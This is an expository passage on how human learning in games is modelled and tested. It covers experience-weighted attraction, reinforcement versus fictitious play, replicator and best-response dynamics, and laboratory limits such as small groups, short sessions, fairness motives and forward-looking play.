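Other researchers fit learning rules to individual choices. The best-known hybrid is experience-weighted attraction, which Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted to three sets of experimental data. Each strategy *j* has a score, called its attraction, and players choose strategies with higher attractions more often, for example by the logit rule. After each round, the attraction becomes

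Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t − 1)Aⱼ(t − 1) + wⱼπⱼ(t)]/N(t), where N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1.

Here πⱼ(t) is the payoff strategy *j* earned in that round, or would have earned. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the strategy the player used and δ for all the others, and φ sets how quickly old payoffs fade. If δ is 0, people learn only from the payoffs they received, as in reinforcement learning. If δ is 1 and ρ equals φ, they follow a version of fictitious play that can give recent rounds more weight.

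Camerer and Ho generally estimated δ, the weight on forgone payoffs, at around 0.5. Suppose a hunter goes for hare while the other hunts stag. Hare's attraction gains the 3 the hunter earned, while stag's gains only 2, half of what stag would have earned. The hunter therefore leans further towards hare, although stag was the better reply. Camerer and Ho generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure fictitious play, though belief-based learning did better in some constant-sum games.

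This doesn't decide between the replicator and best-response dynamics, because the two can differ only in ρ. Suppose δ and φ are 1 and players choose by the logit rule. If ρ is 1, attractions are essentially average payoffs, and the rule is stochastic fictitious play. If ρ is 0, they are total payoffs, and the rule is exponential weights, a discrete form of the replicator dynamic. Camerer and Ho's estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to φ. Their model also leaves out copying other people, since each player learns only from payoffs to their own strategies.

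A model with more parameters can fit better without being closer to the truth, as Golman and Page point out. Camerer and Ho guarded against this by estimating their model on part of the data and predicting the rest. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong later replaced the main parameters with functions of experience, which left only one to estimate. Across seven games, this version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original model did, and reliably better than an equilibrium model with random errors.

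People may also differ from one another or change rules as they learn. *Rule Learning in Symmetric Normal-Form Games* reports an experiment with two runs of 15 rounds in five-by-five games. It strongly rejects simultaneous best response in favour of a model in which people shift towards rules that have worked well, and it finds differences between individuals. Such mixtures of rules can affect which equilibrium is selected, as Golman's five-action game showed.

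The choice of game can also make it hard to test which dynamic people follow. Researchers cannot tell the replicator dynamic from the best-response dynamic by the final outcome of a symmetric two-by-two game. Haruvy and Stahl's experiments used a three-action game, but the two dynamics still predict the same outcome from most starting states, including an even split and populations in which nearly everyone begins with the best reply to an even split. Golman and Page cite two comparisons, by Feltovich and by Salmon, that found only small differences between the predictions of reinforcement and belief-based learning in existing experiments.

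Golman and Page suggest using their own games instead. Their three-action family would be awkward in a laboratory because, with *N* = 5, payoffs range from −123 to 2, and the outcome from an even split depends partly on a payoff difference of 1.4, which subjects might ignore. Their stag hunt with predators looks more practical, because payoffs range only from −25 to 25 and the two dynamics lead to different outcomes from an even split. Experimenters could create an even split by assigning subjects' first actions, as Oprea and colleagues did.

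The rule people use may depend on what they can observe. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) studied markets in which a few firms repeatedly choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Subjects did not know the payoff function but saw every firm's output and profit. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces most also earns most, so copying it pushes output above the Nash level. Output became highly competitive within 50 periods, as expected if subjects imitate the highest earner.

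### What the laboratory leaves out

The dynamics describe large populations, and most of these groups had between six and twelve members. In a group of six, one person's switch changes a share by 17 percentage points, which can move the group across a boundary that a large population would not cross. Oprea and colleagues report that Daniel Friedman, in experiments published in 1996, found more behaviour inconsistent with standard evolutionary theory in populations of fewer than six players. Crawford estimates that the smallest group that behaves like a large one has between three and five people.

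Short experiments can also fail to show where play would eventually settle. Friedman's 1996 study included two-population Hawk-Dove, with 10 to 16 rounds of each game. Play came within one person of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent of cases, and stayed within two people of the unstable mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent. Those results alone might suggest that the mixed equilibrium was stable. Predictions about rare errors are even harder to test, because even in a small group it can take hundreds of rounds for enough people to make errors at the same time.

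In dozens of ultimatum experiments with $10 to divide, proposers offered $4 or $5 on average, and responders rejected offers of $2 or less about half the time. In Gale and colleagues' replicator simulation, offers settled at 22.5 per cent of the money. The simulation correctly shows that low offers need not prevail, but people offer about twice as much. Experimenters control how much money people earn but not what else they care about, and many responders seem willing to give up money to punish an unfair offer, a motive that the model leaves out.

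Finally, people can look ahead. Suppose four members of a group in Van Huyck and colleagues' game choose 7 or less and three choose 8 or more. If one of the four switches to 10, the median rises to at least 8, and the group can go on to the equilibrium that pays everyone 52 cents more per round. Crawford thinks these groups were large enough for people to ignore their own influence. The players also could not see how close the others were to the boundary between 7 and 8. In Friedman and colleagues' markets, each firm could see exactly what its rivals did. After about 100 periods, output began to fall, passed the Nash level without settling there and eventually reached collusive levels, where every firm earns more than in equilibrium but could gain in the short run by producing more.
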